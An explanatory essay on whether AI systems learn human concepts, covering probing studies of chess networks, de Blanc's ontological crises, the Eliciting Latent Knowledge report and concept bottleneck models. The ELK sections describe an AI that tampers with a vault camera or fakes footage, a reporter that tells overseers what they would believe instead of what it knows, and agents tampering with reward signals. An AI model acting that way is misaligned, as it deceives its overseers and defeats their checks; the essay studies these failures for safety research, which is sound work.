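*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations learned from different kinds of data match, but finds no good reason to infer that they match some underlying reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) questions whether similarity scores can establish what a network represents. If part of a network becomes active for pictures of wolves in snow, that correlation alone can't show whether that part represents wolves, snow, or the broader category "wolves or snow".

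The objection about human-scale data explains the present evidence well, and supporters of convergence have few results that could answer it. In practice, the objection is also partly reassuring, because a system that learns from human writing is likely to acquire human concepts, whether or not those concepts reflect how the world is organised. Huh and colleagues, for example, reproduced an earlier finding that language models trained only on text arrange colours much as human vision does.

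The reassurance is weaker for systems that learn from something else, or that work on questions people have never written about. It is useful to know that networks agree on everyday photographs, but two different sets of concepts would be hardest to tell apart there, much as Newton's concept of mass is hard to tell from Einstein's at low speeds.

### Human categories in language models

The studies so far mostly compare networks with each other, and two networks could agree while both differ from people. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with people directly. It uses data from 1970s experiments in which psychologists asked people how well items fitted a category, for instance whether a chair is a good example of furniture. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

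Shani and colleagues grouped the same items by how similarly each of more than 40 language models represented them. At each model's best layer, the groups scored about 0.55 on average for agreement with the human categories, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. Size made little difference. BERT, an older model with 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. These results count against the expectation that models move steadily towards or away from human categories as they get larger.

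As with pictures and captions, the models agreed with people less on distinctions within a category than on broad categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. A model whose concept of a bird had the same structure would represent "robin" as closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. In most of the models, this closeness correlated with people's ratings of typicality at less than 0.2.

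Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress information efficiently while people keep more of its nuance. The evidence for efficiency is weaker than it looks, because their score rewards groups whose members lie close together, and the method that formed the models' groups also groups items by closeness. This put the human categories at a disadvantage. A model could also store typicality in some way other than the closeness of two words, so a model that fails this test might still answer correctly when asked which bird is more typical. Their analysis also requires access to a model's internal activity, so it could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

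### Chess without human teachers

AlphaZero is a fairer test of whether human concepts arise naturally, because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts in it using probes (*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, 2021). A probe is a simple formula or classifier trained on a network's internal activity to test whether a concept can be read from it. The researchers scored 100,000 positions from human games for concepts such as king safety, mostly with formulas from the chess program Stockfish. They then trained probes to predict these scores from each layer of AlphaZero's network.

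The probes could detect many of the concepts, and most became easier to detect as AlphaZero trained. A probe halfway through the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score for a position. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. AlphaZero's relative values for the pieces were also close to the conventional ones.

Some of the probes' mistakes have a simple explanation. In all twelve of the worst cases where a probe rated White's position too highly, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore a capture like this because the program then searches ahead, while AlphaZero's network has to account for it.

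AlphaZero can't have copied these concepts from people, so this is good evidence for natural abstraction, at least in a game where people and the machine have the same board, rules and aim. But the probes could not find some human concepts, many of them involving pawns, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features that human games lack.

A later study suggests that human concepts fade as a chess network gets closer to choosing its move. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues examined a 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They looked for six concepts, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, where pawns protect a knight deep in the opponent's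 half. In early layers, their best probe identified the concepts with up to about 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically dropped to between 50 and 65%, where guessing would score about 50%. They conclude that the network's processing is humanlike in the early layers but becomes alien in the late ones.

The drop appeared with all three types of probe, but there are less dramatic explanations for it. McGrath and colleagues had seen similar drops in AlphaZero for threats and for the balance of pieces. They suggested that the network either discards this information after using it or stores it in a more complex form that their probes can't read. Late layers have to produce a move, and they may no longer need the concepts that led to it. Threats of checkmate, however, became easier to read in AlphaZero's later layers.

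The scores that Lomasov and colleagues report also depend heavily on the probe. Two of their probes read only the network's activity for the candidate move, while the third also read its activity for the whole board. The third could have matched the simpler of the other two by ignoring the extra information, yet it usually scored 10 to 15 points lower. Its low scores must therefore come partly from the probe or its training, and the same may be true of low scores in late layers.

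They also tried the probes on Chess960, a chess variant that shuffles the pieces' starting positions so that players can't rely on memorised openings. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%, which they take as a sign that the network had memorised patterns instead of understanding the concept. But they had trained the probe on ordinary chess, so the probe may have failed to adapt, not the network. Training the probes on Chess960 alone gave still lower accuracy for several concepts, which is unsurprising with only 40 positions per concept.

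Lomasov and colleagues say that the network becomes less human-like as it becomes more capable, but their experiment can't show this because it compares layers of a single network rather than weaker networks with stronger ones. McGrath and colleagues did follow a network as it improved, and most of the human concepts became easier to find.

How different two networks appear also depends on how closely researchers compare them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that small networks trained on the same kind of arithmetic can use the same overall method even when their detailed mechanisms differ. A chess network might likewise have the same general plan as a human player but represent the details of that plan in an unfamiliar way.

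### How far the history of science carries over

The rival chemists of the 1780s shared their senses, their instruments and most of their language, and some of them, like Cavendish, knew both theories well. AI systems share only some of these things with us. AlphaZero plays chess on the same board we do, but it has no language. A language model uses our words, though it may have received no sensory data about the things they describe, such as flames.

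A language model has an advantage over the chemists because it can learn from the writings of both Priestley and Lavoisier and use either vocabulary on request, without choosing between them. People can also keep using older concepts, as engineers do with Newton's mechanics. So an AI that develops new concepts need not lose ours. It could understand them very well and use them whenever it talks to us, while relying on the new ones to make its predictions.

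The history of science may also make the problem look easier than it is. Every successful theory in that history used concepts that people could learn, because a theory that nobody could teach would not have spread. Training a network to predict or to win a game doesn't select for such concepts. Training a language model to produce text that people find useful does favor human concepts, but mainly in the text it produces.

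A successful probe shows that a network has information about a concept, or about something that usually accompanies it, but can't easily show whether the network relies on that concept. To find out whether AlphaZero uses the idea that a queen is open to capture, researchers would have to change only that fact and see whether AlphaZero chooses a different move. McGrath and colleagues explain that this is difficult because changing one fact can change another. For example, if the queen is shielding its own king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers could instead alter the network's internal activity directly, but this might put the network into a state that never occurs in play, and its next move would then be poor evidence of how it normally chooses.

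## Why might an AI's knowledge have no honest translation into our terms?

An AI system that develops new concepts can also keep ours, but someone still has to connect the two. A person who asks about a diamond needs an answer drawn from the model that makes the system's predictions, and that model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond. The same difficulty affects goals, because people write them in human concepts.

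### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, says an agent faces an "ontological crisis" when it replaces the ontology in which its programmers defined its goal. For example, programmers might tell an agent to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may not be able to tell which states meet the goal.

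The programmers could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of the agent's inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same in any ontology. De Blanc rejects this approach because people care about the temperature itself, and an agent that pursues a signal may tamper with it.

De Blanc's solution is a map φ from the new ontology, O₂, back to the old one, O₁. If U(t) is the value of an old state t, then the value of a new state s is U(φ(s)). If φ gives several old states with different probabilities, the value of s is the average of U over those states, weighted by their probabilities.

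To find φ, de Blanc compares what the two ontologies predict. Take a new state, translate it into the old ontology with φ, work out there what an action x would do, and translate the result back with a second map, ψ. The result should be close to what the new ontology predicts directly:

ψ ∘ T₁ˣ ∘ φ ≈ T₂ˣ,

where T₁ˣ and T₂ˣ give the effects of action x in the old and new ontologies. The same should hold in the opposite direction, and both ontologies should predict similar sensor readings. A program adjusts φ and ψ to make the total disagreement as small as it can.

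De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns that the corridor has five locations. The table shows the best map from ten runs of the program, and the values that map gives for this goal and for a second goal, in which each step to the right is worth 1.

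| New location | Old location | Value if only the right end counts | Value if each step counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The agent will go to the right end, as its programmers would want. But even this small change of ontology loses information. De Blanc remarks that translating a state into the other ontology and back nearly recovers it, but this is true only of the two ends. The middle location is recovered only 28% of the time, because a four-location corridor has no middle location.

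De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models that have a finite list of states and share the same sensors and actions, and the computation becomes unmanageable for large ontologies. A crude map can also stop an agent short of its goal. Suppose a robot values getting as far as possible along a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and then discovers that each position is really ten smaller ones. If φ rounds down, positions 90 to 99 all have the value of the old position 9, so the robot has no reason to go past 90. A map that uses probabilities, like de Blanc's, can smooth out these steps, but this assumes the programmers would want a smooth scale.

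φ also cannot supply a preference about a distinction that the old ontology did not make. If it maps both wild coho and hatchery coho to "coho", it gives them the same value, even though people disagreed about whether to value them equally under the Endangered Species Act.

Scientists who replace one set of concepts with another often learn how to translate between the two as they do so. Relativity, for example, came with a formula that connects its masses with Newton's. Training a neural network produces no such formula. The post *repl s and elk* proposes a similar translation from a machine's model of reality to a person's, but notes that someone still has to say what properties the translation should have.

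### The vault and the diamond

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, study the same problem for an AI's answers. They imagine a vault that contains a diamond, a camera, and machinery so complicated that an AI has to operate it for the owner. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the camera's images and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out a plan whose video looks good.

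Some plans look good only because they replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in these cases, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a second part that reads the predictor's internal activity and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answers, and hope it will also be right about scenes they can't judge.

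Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator maps what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor's model records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country. A human simulator starts from the predicted video and reports what a person watching it would believe. The formula for the question about a cat in the room describes a human simulator if the AI supplies the images.

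As long as people label the training scenes correctly, both reporters give the same answers and get the same score. If people make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces them. The reporters disagree when a plan fakes the camera footage so well that a person could not tell the diamond is gone. The translator answers that it is gone, and the simulator answers that it is still there. An AI that chose its plans by the simulator's answers would have an incentive to tamper with the camera.

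The owner could install more cameras, and Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible. But they want a method that works in the worst case, even when a plan defeats every sensor.

### Can people learn enough to supply better answers?

Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker describes a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. The situation has to be possible but need not be likely.

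The builder could have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then train the reporter on the operator's answers. If the camera's software has a hundred flaws, the operator knows which one the plan exploits, while an observer may check only a few others and see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer will be penalized in training. But the breaker can describe a reporter that simulates a perfectly thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. That reporter would pass the training and still miss an attack based on physics that people don't know.

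Next, the builder can try to expand what people know, using AI assistants that propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest. The breaker replies that gradient descent may be a faster way to learn than this kind of science. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly adjusts the network's numbers to reduce its errors. It can keep any change that improves predictions, whereas scientists make changes they understand. For example, it might be much easier to train a network that predicts how proteins fold than one that can also explain why a given protein folds that way.

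Christiano and colleagues want a method that needs only slightly more computation than training the AI without it, because otherwise developers would have a reason to skip it. Within that limit, people might learn everything science could teach them and still lack some of the predictor's knowledge. As a small example, neural networks could distinguish photographs of men's eyes from photographs of women's eyes before ophthalmologists knew what to look for.

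The builder's most ambitious proposal is to use gradient descent to find the change to people's model of the world that would let them predict best. People would then adopt the new model. This could work if the search added a theory of transistors and left "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. But the best model may discard these terms, and people who adopted it could predict every image from the camera without being able to say whether the diamond was in the vault. Christiano and colleagues add that the model might keep the old terms but change their meanings, which would be just as bad, or worse if nobody noticed. The meanings of "mass" and "species" have already changed in this way on a smaller scale.

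They do not conclude that translation is impossible. Suppose aliens gave us the code for a simulation that contained us. We might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover its rules ourselves, but perhaps only a few years to find ourselves in it once it was running. We would still need a way to recognise the right match between the code and everyday things. If we trained a reporter to find that match, we might get a human simulator again.

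### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If people can't distinguish the reporters by their answers, they might do so by how the reporters work. A penalty on complexity should favour a direct translator over a human simulator when the predictor is small, because the translator needs only definitions of human terms, while the simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translator may need longer definitions as the predictor grows and its model moves from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields. The simulator stays the same size, so for a large enough predictor it could be simpler than the translator.

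Training could also reward reporters for answering early in the predictor's calculation, before it has worked out the final video. The translator can answer as soon as the calculation reaches the theft. But if a robber takes control of the camera first and decides later whether to steal the diamond, a bad reporter could answer "safe" before the translator can answer, as soon as it has established that the owner would believe the diamond was safe.

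Christiano and colleagues see more promise in comparing answers across many scenes. If tampering is visible in one scene and hidden in another that is nearly identical, a simulator will report it only in the first. The breaker can describe a reporter that keeps its false answers consistent, but this might take more computation than direct translation. They argue that it would not, but call their argument "very far from watertight".

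In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. The group also suggested that mismatched ontologies might account for anywhere from 5% to 50% of the remaining difficulty.

### Three kinds of mismatch

Most of the clear examples of mismatch come from physics. People think about solid objects and liquids, while an AI's model might contain only atoms and empty space. Christiano and colleagues find this scenario useful but don't think it is very likely. If it did happen, they would expect scientists to have an unusually good chance of keeping up with gradient descent, and the right translation to be relatively easy to identify.

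An AI's concepts might be at a higher level than ours. It could make long-term predictions from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread through societies, without representing what any individual wants or believes. Someone could work out what those principles imply about individuals, but training might still produce a reporter that only predicts how people would answer.

Christiano and colleagues worry most about mismatches too messy to describe as the model's concepts being higher-level or lower-level than ours. A model might mix rules about how to reason with beliefs about the world, or use a tangle of correlations that captures real patterns but has no levels. Parts of it might not resemble anything a person would call a concept. They point out that people could recognise some computations inside large language models but could not recognise many others.

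If they are right, we can learn only so much about AI from phlogiston. Priestley and Lavoisier could each state a theory in sentences that we can compare. Even species, the messiest of the historical cases, has definitions that biologists can compare. These cases show that translation can fail between two orderly sets of concepts, but not how much worse the failure would be if one set were not orderly.

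They also don't show whether AI models are messy in this way. Christiano and colleagues present this as a possibility, but also consider it plausible that AI systems think mostly in familiar concepts. The chess studies fit either view, since probes found many human concepts in AlphaZero but missed others.

### Questions with clear answers

Christiano and colleagues ask a reporter only for correct answers to questions that already make sense to the person asking, in cases where anyone who understood the events would find the answer clear. The reporter doesn't have to explain new concepts, and it may describe events beyond human understanding as chance.

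Christiano and colleagues apply this to a case where an AI attributes flu to viruses but people attribute it to miasma, or bad air. If ten people catch flu at a party, the reporter should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people explain by miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, the reporter should not blame miasma, even though the pattern looks the same. They admit that the boundaries are fuzzy, because miasma theory is not detailed enough to give many questions a clear answer.

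By the same rule, a reporter should tell a chemist of 1775 that lead contains phlogiston, since something real about lead explains why it can become a calx. The rule helps less with "nitrous air", because the chemist's different uses of "phlogiston" referred to different things.

Everyday objects are an easier case. An AI that models the world only as changing physical fields may have no single item that stands for a chair. The reporter should still say yes when asked whether this is the chair that was here a minute ago. But if someone has secretly replaced the chair with an identical one, it would be wrong to say that nothing has happened to it. The reporter needs to be right about why the chair looks the same, and it can do that without settling what makes it the same chair.

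Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance such answers would be enough for safety. If people stay alive, healthy and free to learn, they can settle the harder questions later, and if it becomes unclear whether they are alive and well, something has already gone wrong.

Their argument is persuasive for threats to people's lives, but less so for things people would value only after learning to distinguish them. Suppose a ranger who believes there is one species of African elephant asks whether elephants still live in a country. "Yes" is a clear and correct answer even if every forest elephant there has died. The reporter could warn that its answer omits a distinction the ranger doesn't make. But if the AI's model is much finer than ours, almost every answer might need such a warning, and the ranger would not know which warnings mattered.

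### Extending a concept takes values

The facts alone may not settle how a concept applies to a strange case. For example, a machine might rebuild things as their mirror images, down to the molecules. A diamond's owner would probably accept the mirrored diamond as the same diamond. A mirrored dog might seem healthy but would starve, because its body could not use ordinary food. Whether the mirroring matters depends on what people want from diamonds and dogs.

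This suggests an argument against any method that extends human concepts automatically and safely. Suppose a method takes people's answers to easy factual questions and produces a reporter that never wrongly answers yes and correctly answers yes in at least one new case. People can add the new case to the easy ones and apply the method again. If they can always repeat this, the reporter will eventually handle every case, including the mirrored dog. But handling every case requires knowing what people value, and the method started only with answers to factual questions. Either no such method exists, or it must get information about values from somewhere.

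The weak point is the repetition, because errors accumulate. If each round has a 1% chance of adding a wrong answer, the chance of getting through 100 rounds without one is about 37%. Going over the same evidence again can't add information it lacks, so a reporter's confidence should fall as it moves further from the easy cases.

A reporter could also call strange cases unclear, and the AI could keep to plans that leave the diamond in the vault in the ordinary sense. This is close to what Christiano and colleagues want, but the reporter would have to recognise which cases are strange. Mirroring a dog would kill it, while moving it a metre to the left would do no harm, though both are simple geometric changes. People could forbid mirroring, but they would also have to think of every other harmful change.

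A system trained on a great deal of human writing may have learned enough about dogs and their owners to distinguish the two cases. In that case it does use values to extend the concept, but they come from its training data, so its users would need to check them as well as its facts.

### Interpretations that fit any answers

A reporter may use the predictor's internal activity and still misinterpret it. *ELK Thought Dump*, a post about the 2021 report, treats the problem as mainly one of semantics, the question of what gives something its meaning. Training answers alone can't determine what the activity means.

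Suppose people train a reporter on 20 scenes, and the predictor's activity is different in each. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to answer yes or no to "Is the diamond in the vault?" across the 20 scenes. For each of these, some rule maps the activity to those answers, even if the rule is just a list pairing each scene's activity with an answer. So even if people label some scenes wrongly, some interpretation of the predictor's activity matches their labels.

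*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves a related result about a common way of studying networks. Researchers propose an algorithm that a network might be following and match the algorithm's steps to parts of the network's activity. They then alter that activity and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. If the matching rules can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any algorithm fits any network perfectly.

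Experiments on two tasks gave nearly perfect matches even for untrained networks with random weights. The matching rules also worked on examples not used to find them, so the usual check for overfitting would not have exposed the problem. *General agents contain world models* (2025) makes a similar point about behaviour: it may be possible to assign a specific world model and goal to an agent that acts purely at random, but this doesn't show that the agent has learned anything.

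One remedy is to allow only simple rules, as Li and colleagues did in their definition of a world model. This excludes long lists of scenes, but it may also exclude the right translation, because the direct translator for a large predictor could be very complicated. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear rules, a simple kind, if researchers have reason to believe the network stores the concept linearly. Otherwise they have to weigh accuracy against complexity case by case.

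People learn one another's meanings despite the same problem. Wentworth and Lorell start from the philosopher W. V. Quine's point that two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures. They observe that babies still learn a new word from a handful of examples, so babies must have ruled out nearly all its possible meanings before hearing it. If an AI's training rules out the same meanings, a modest number of answers could be enough to find the right translation.

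Their theorem about natural latents identifies some concepts for which this hope is reasonable. It also allows for approximation, since its conditions seldom hold exactly for interesting concepts. If they nearly hold, one agent's concept is nearly a function of the other's. But people would still have to distinguish the right translation from all the false ones that fit their answers.

### What training on answers can guarantee

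Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn part of the 2021 argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the agent's own best guess. Formally, the answer y to a question about Y is honest if, for every alternative ŷ,

P(Y = y | what the agent observes) ≥ P(Y = ŷ | what the agent observes),

where P comes from the agent's own model of the world. In their example, an AI reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed and has to say whether the sun was shining, which its developers did not record.

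One theorem shows that if graders make mistakes an agent can learn to predict, any agent able to get the best possible score in all circumstances will simulate the graders. For example, graders might wrongly assume that the sun never shines while it rains, and so mislabel 5 days in every 100. An agent that always knows the weather and reports it honestly will score 95, while one that copies the graders' labels will score 100.

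Another theorem shows that if graders make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may or may not produce a simulator. The result applies only to training methods that do not favour any fully capable agent over another, so "impossibility" in the title is somewhat overstated. A method that examined an agent's internal activity, or favoured honest agents in some other way, might still succeed.

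Friedl and colleagues deliberately set ontology mismatch aside by assuming that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Their theorems therefore show that a simulator can appear even when every human term has an exact counterpart in the agent's model. They also ask what an honest answer would be to a question about something with no counterpart in the agent's model, but leave this to future work.

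*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a way to influence what a language model learns from imperfect graders. The method conditions the model on the quality of oversight, which varies during training. Users then ask for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. The proposal builds on evidence that models often have relevant knowledge before they express it reliably.

But no ideal evaluator takes part in training, so the model has to extrapolate from worse ones. It might learn to report everything it knows, or only what a perfectly thorough person would believe, like the observer who checks all hundred flaws in the camera's software. If an attack relied on physics that the model knew but people didn't, only a model that had learned to report everything it knows would report the attack.

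## How much accuracy does a model lose when it must use human concepts?

Developers can measure how much accuracy a model loses from a concept constraint inside it by training another model on the same data without the constraint and comparing their scores.

### How a concept bottleneck model works

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. Researchers usually test such models on a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, in which people have marked features such as a black wing or a curved beak. The model names a bird in two steps:

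1. A network takes in the photograph and gives each of 112 concepts a number between 0 and 1, for example 0.9 for "black wings".
2. A simpler part of the model takes in only those 112 numbers and computes a score for each species, often by adding them up with different weights. The species with the highest score is the answer.

Developers can train the two parts separately, one after the other, or together. If they train the parts together, mistakes about the species also change how the network estimates the concepts.

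A user can correct a wrong concept, and the model then recomputes its answer. *Chat-CBM* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that mistook a crested auklet, a seabird, for a rhinoceros auklet after wrongly listing its eye and bill as black. When a user replied that the eye is white and the bill orange-red, the model changed its answer to crested auklet. The user could type this correction because the system uses a language model to predict the answer from the concepts. In an ordinary bottleneck model, the user changes the concepts' numerical values.

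Users can also add information before the model makes a mistake. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) suggests that a radiologist could tell a model about bone spurs before it processes an X-ray. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested concept corrections on a task with artificial robots, where the researchers knew which concepts mattered. Corrections made most models more accurate if the concept list was good, but could make them less accurate if a program had generated the list.

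### When the constraint costs nothing

Let X be the photograph, C the concepts and Y the species. The constraint is free if the photograph tells us nothing more about the species once we know the concepts:

I(Y; X | C) = 0.

The left-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much learning X would reduce uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows C.

Suppose four bird species are equally common, and the list of concepts gives two of them the same description. A bottleneck model can recognise the other two every time but has to guess between the pair, so its accuracy can't exceed 75%. If the photographs show the difference, an unconstrained model could reach 100%. The concepts leave out one bit of information for each bird in the pair and none for the others, or half a bit per bird on average.

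The condition guarantees only that the best possible bottleneck model loses no accuracy. A real one still has to learn to recognise the concepts, and may do so badly. The concepts can also leave out information without lowering accuracy. If the missing information would raise the probability of one species from 70% to 90%, the model's best answer is the same with or without it, although its confidence should differ.

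A concept set is incomplete if it leaves out relevant information. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that most real concept sets are incomplete, because labelling every example is expensive and it is hard to know in advance which concepts a task will need. A model can't reliably recognise reptiles, for instance, if nobody thought to include scales. The chemist of 1775 had the same difficulty with water and mercury calx because he had no concept of oxygen.

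### How large the loss is in practice

He and colleagues compared bottleneck models with an unconstrained network on three collections of photographs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Concepts | Unconstrained | Bottleneck | Bottleneck with yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | 112 | 82.5 | 75.2 | 70.8 |
| 50 kinds of animal | 85 | 95.3 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
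| 5 types of white blood cell | 31 | 99.7 | 98.8 | 95.9 |

The bottleneck lowers accuracy by 7 points for the birds, 3 for the animals and 1 for the blood cells. Allowing only yes or no for each concept lowers it by another 2 to 5 points. A number between 0 and 1 can represent reasonable doubt about a half-hidden crest, but it can also carry information beyond what the named concept means, which is called leakage.

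Their own system, which used a language model in the second step, scored 81.5% on the birds and 96.4% on the animals. The animal score was slightly better than the unconstrained network's, but the language model also received descriptions of the most likely species, which gave it knowledge the unconstrained network lacked.

The 7-point gap for birds probably understates the loss in accuracy, because a network can match every concept label by recognising the species and reproducing its list. Researchers chose the concepts for each species by majority vote and gave every photograph of that species the same labels, even if a feature was out of sight. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found that these shared labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time.

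Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the labels for individual photographs, without showing them the photographs. The best one named the right species only 37.5% of the time. A model using the same features could score higher, because a single online worker labelled each photograph and sometimes made mistakes, and a network may detect shades of difference that a yes-or-no label misses. But 37.5% is so far below the bottleneck model's 75.2% that the listed visible features can hardly account for all of its accuracy. A model that really used only those features might lose much more than 7 points.

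### More concepts, or better ones

A model loses more accuracy when its list of concepts is shorter. With only 22 of the bird concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga's bottleneck model scored 47.6%, compared with 73.3% for a version that allowed leakage.

Adding concepts improves accuracy less and less, at least when a program chooses them well. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's activity into thousands of patterns, only a few of which are active at once. The method then builds a bottleneck one pattern at a time. In each round, it finds the images on which the bottleneck differs most from an unconstrained model and adds the pattern that best explains the difference. On a set of ten easily distinguished categories, the eleventh round added a pattern for toothed chains, which helped the model recognise chainsaws.

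On six sets of images, the finished models used 34 to 447 concepts and scored between 2.2 points below and 1.1 points above the unconstrained model. For three of the sets, 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the finished model's accuracy. The model for skin lesions needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of its final accuracy and more than twice as many to reach 98%, and it still lost the most accuracy.

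The program found the patterns and an AI agent then named them, so people did not choose these concepts. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names, but their experiments did not require it. Their results suggest that a model can have quite a narrow bottleneck without losing much accuracy, but don't show how much accuracy it would lose with concepts that people already had.

A small gap can also mean that there is no real bottleneck. In several recent models, both steps only multiply by fixed weights and add. If f(x) is the network's description of an image, the first step computes W₁f(x) and the second computes W₂W₁f(x). Since W₂W₁ is itself a table of weights, the second step can undo the first if the list of concepts is long enough. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concepts in such a model with random strings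 of letters, and it still recognised more than 85% of images from 100 categories. They recommend adding a non-linear step before the concepts, so that the two tables can't merge into one. Developers can also test their own models with nonsense concepts. If these work as well as real ones, the reported gap doesn't measure how much accuracy the model loses by using human concepts.

### When a missing concept makes the others disagree

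A missing concept can also make the known ones seem inconsistent. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who believes the Earth is flat and describes every place by its distances from the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, these two distances always add up to half the circumference, about 20,000 kilometres, so anyone who moves closer to one pole moves away from the other.

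If a traveller could descend halfway to the Earth's centre and measure the distances to the two poles along a sphere at that depth, they would add up to only 10,000 kilometres. Going down brings both poles closer at once, which makes no sense to someone with no concept of depth.

Parisini and colleagues call this concept frustration, a term from physics. If each of three magnets tends to point the opposite way from the other two, at least one pair can't. Similarly, if two known concepts tend to move in opposite directions, but a hidden concept pushes both the same way, the three relations conflict.

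To look for frustration in a network, they treat each concept as a direction in the network's internal activity. Two directions are similar if moving along either of them changes the prediction in the same way, and opposed if the changes are opposite. Let Z be the similarity between two known concepts, and let S₁ and S₂ be their similarities to a feature that a sparse autoencoder found in the same activity. The three are frustrated if

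sign(Z) ≠ sign(S₁·S₂).

A pair's frustration score is the largest value of |S₁·S₂| among the features that conflict with it, or zero if none do. A model's score is the average over all pairs of known concepts.

They tested the score on 50 simulations of a flat Earth and 50 of a round one. A network received a scrambled signal about a place and had to predict whether the place was within a certain distance of the user. The average score was 0.20 on the round Earth and 0.13 on the flat one. A similar score based on ordinary angles between directions, which don't depend on the prediction, showed no difference between the two.

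However, the simulation is less convincing than the story. The story requires the two distances to oppose each other, but the simulation spreads places evenly over all depths, which makes the distances slightly positively correlated overall (about 0.14). The bottleneck model was also a little more accurate on the round Earth (82.4% compared with 81.1%), as was the unconstrained model.

### A formula for the loss

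For an idealised task, Parisini and colleagues prove exactly how accurate a model can be if it sees only the known concepts. The concepts follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in several dimensions) centred on zero. Each one has a weight, and the right answer is "yes" if the weighted sum, plus some random noise, is above zero. The best possible accuracy is

1/2 + (1/π)·arctan √(A/B).

A is the part of the sum's variance that the known concepts can explain, including anything they reveal about the hidden ones, and B is the part they can't explain. In full,

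A = φᵀB_kk φ, with φ = ψ_k + B_kk⁻¹ B_ku ψ_u, and B = ψ_uᵀB_temp ψ_u + σ².

Here ψ_k and ψ_u are the weights of the known and hidden concepts, B_kk holds the covariances among the known concepts, and B_ku holds those between the known and hidden ones. B_temp is the variation in the hidden concepts that the known ones can't predict, and σ² is the noise variance.

The simplest case has one known concept, K, one hidden concept, U, weights of 1 and no noise. Let K have a variance of 1, and let U = rK + E, where E is independent of K and also has a variance of 1. Then r is the covariance of K and U. The sum is K + U = (1 + r)K + E, so A = (1 + r)², B = 1, and the best accuracy is

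1/2 + arctan(|1 + r|)/π.

| Covariance r | Best accuracy from K alone | Accuracy from K and U |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81% | 100% |
| 0 | 75% | 100% |
| −0.5 | 65% | 100% |
| −1 | 50% | 100% |
| −2 | 75% | 100% |

If r is positive, a high K suggests a high U, so K is a better guide to the sum. If r is −0.5, a high K suggests a low U, which partly cancels K's effect on the sum. If r is −1, the two cancel completely on average, so a model given only K can do no better than guess.

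At −2 the accuracy is back to 75%, but only because the model now treats a high K as evidence for "no", even though K counts towards "yes". Someone reading the model's weights would get K's effect backwards. The same thing happened with the model that rated asthma as protection against severe pneumonia, where the hidden concept was aggressive treatment. So a hidden concept can both lower a model's accuracy and make its explanation misleading.

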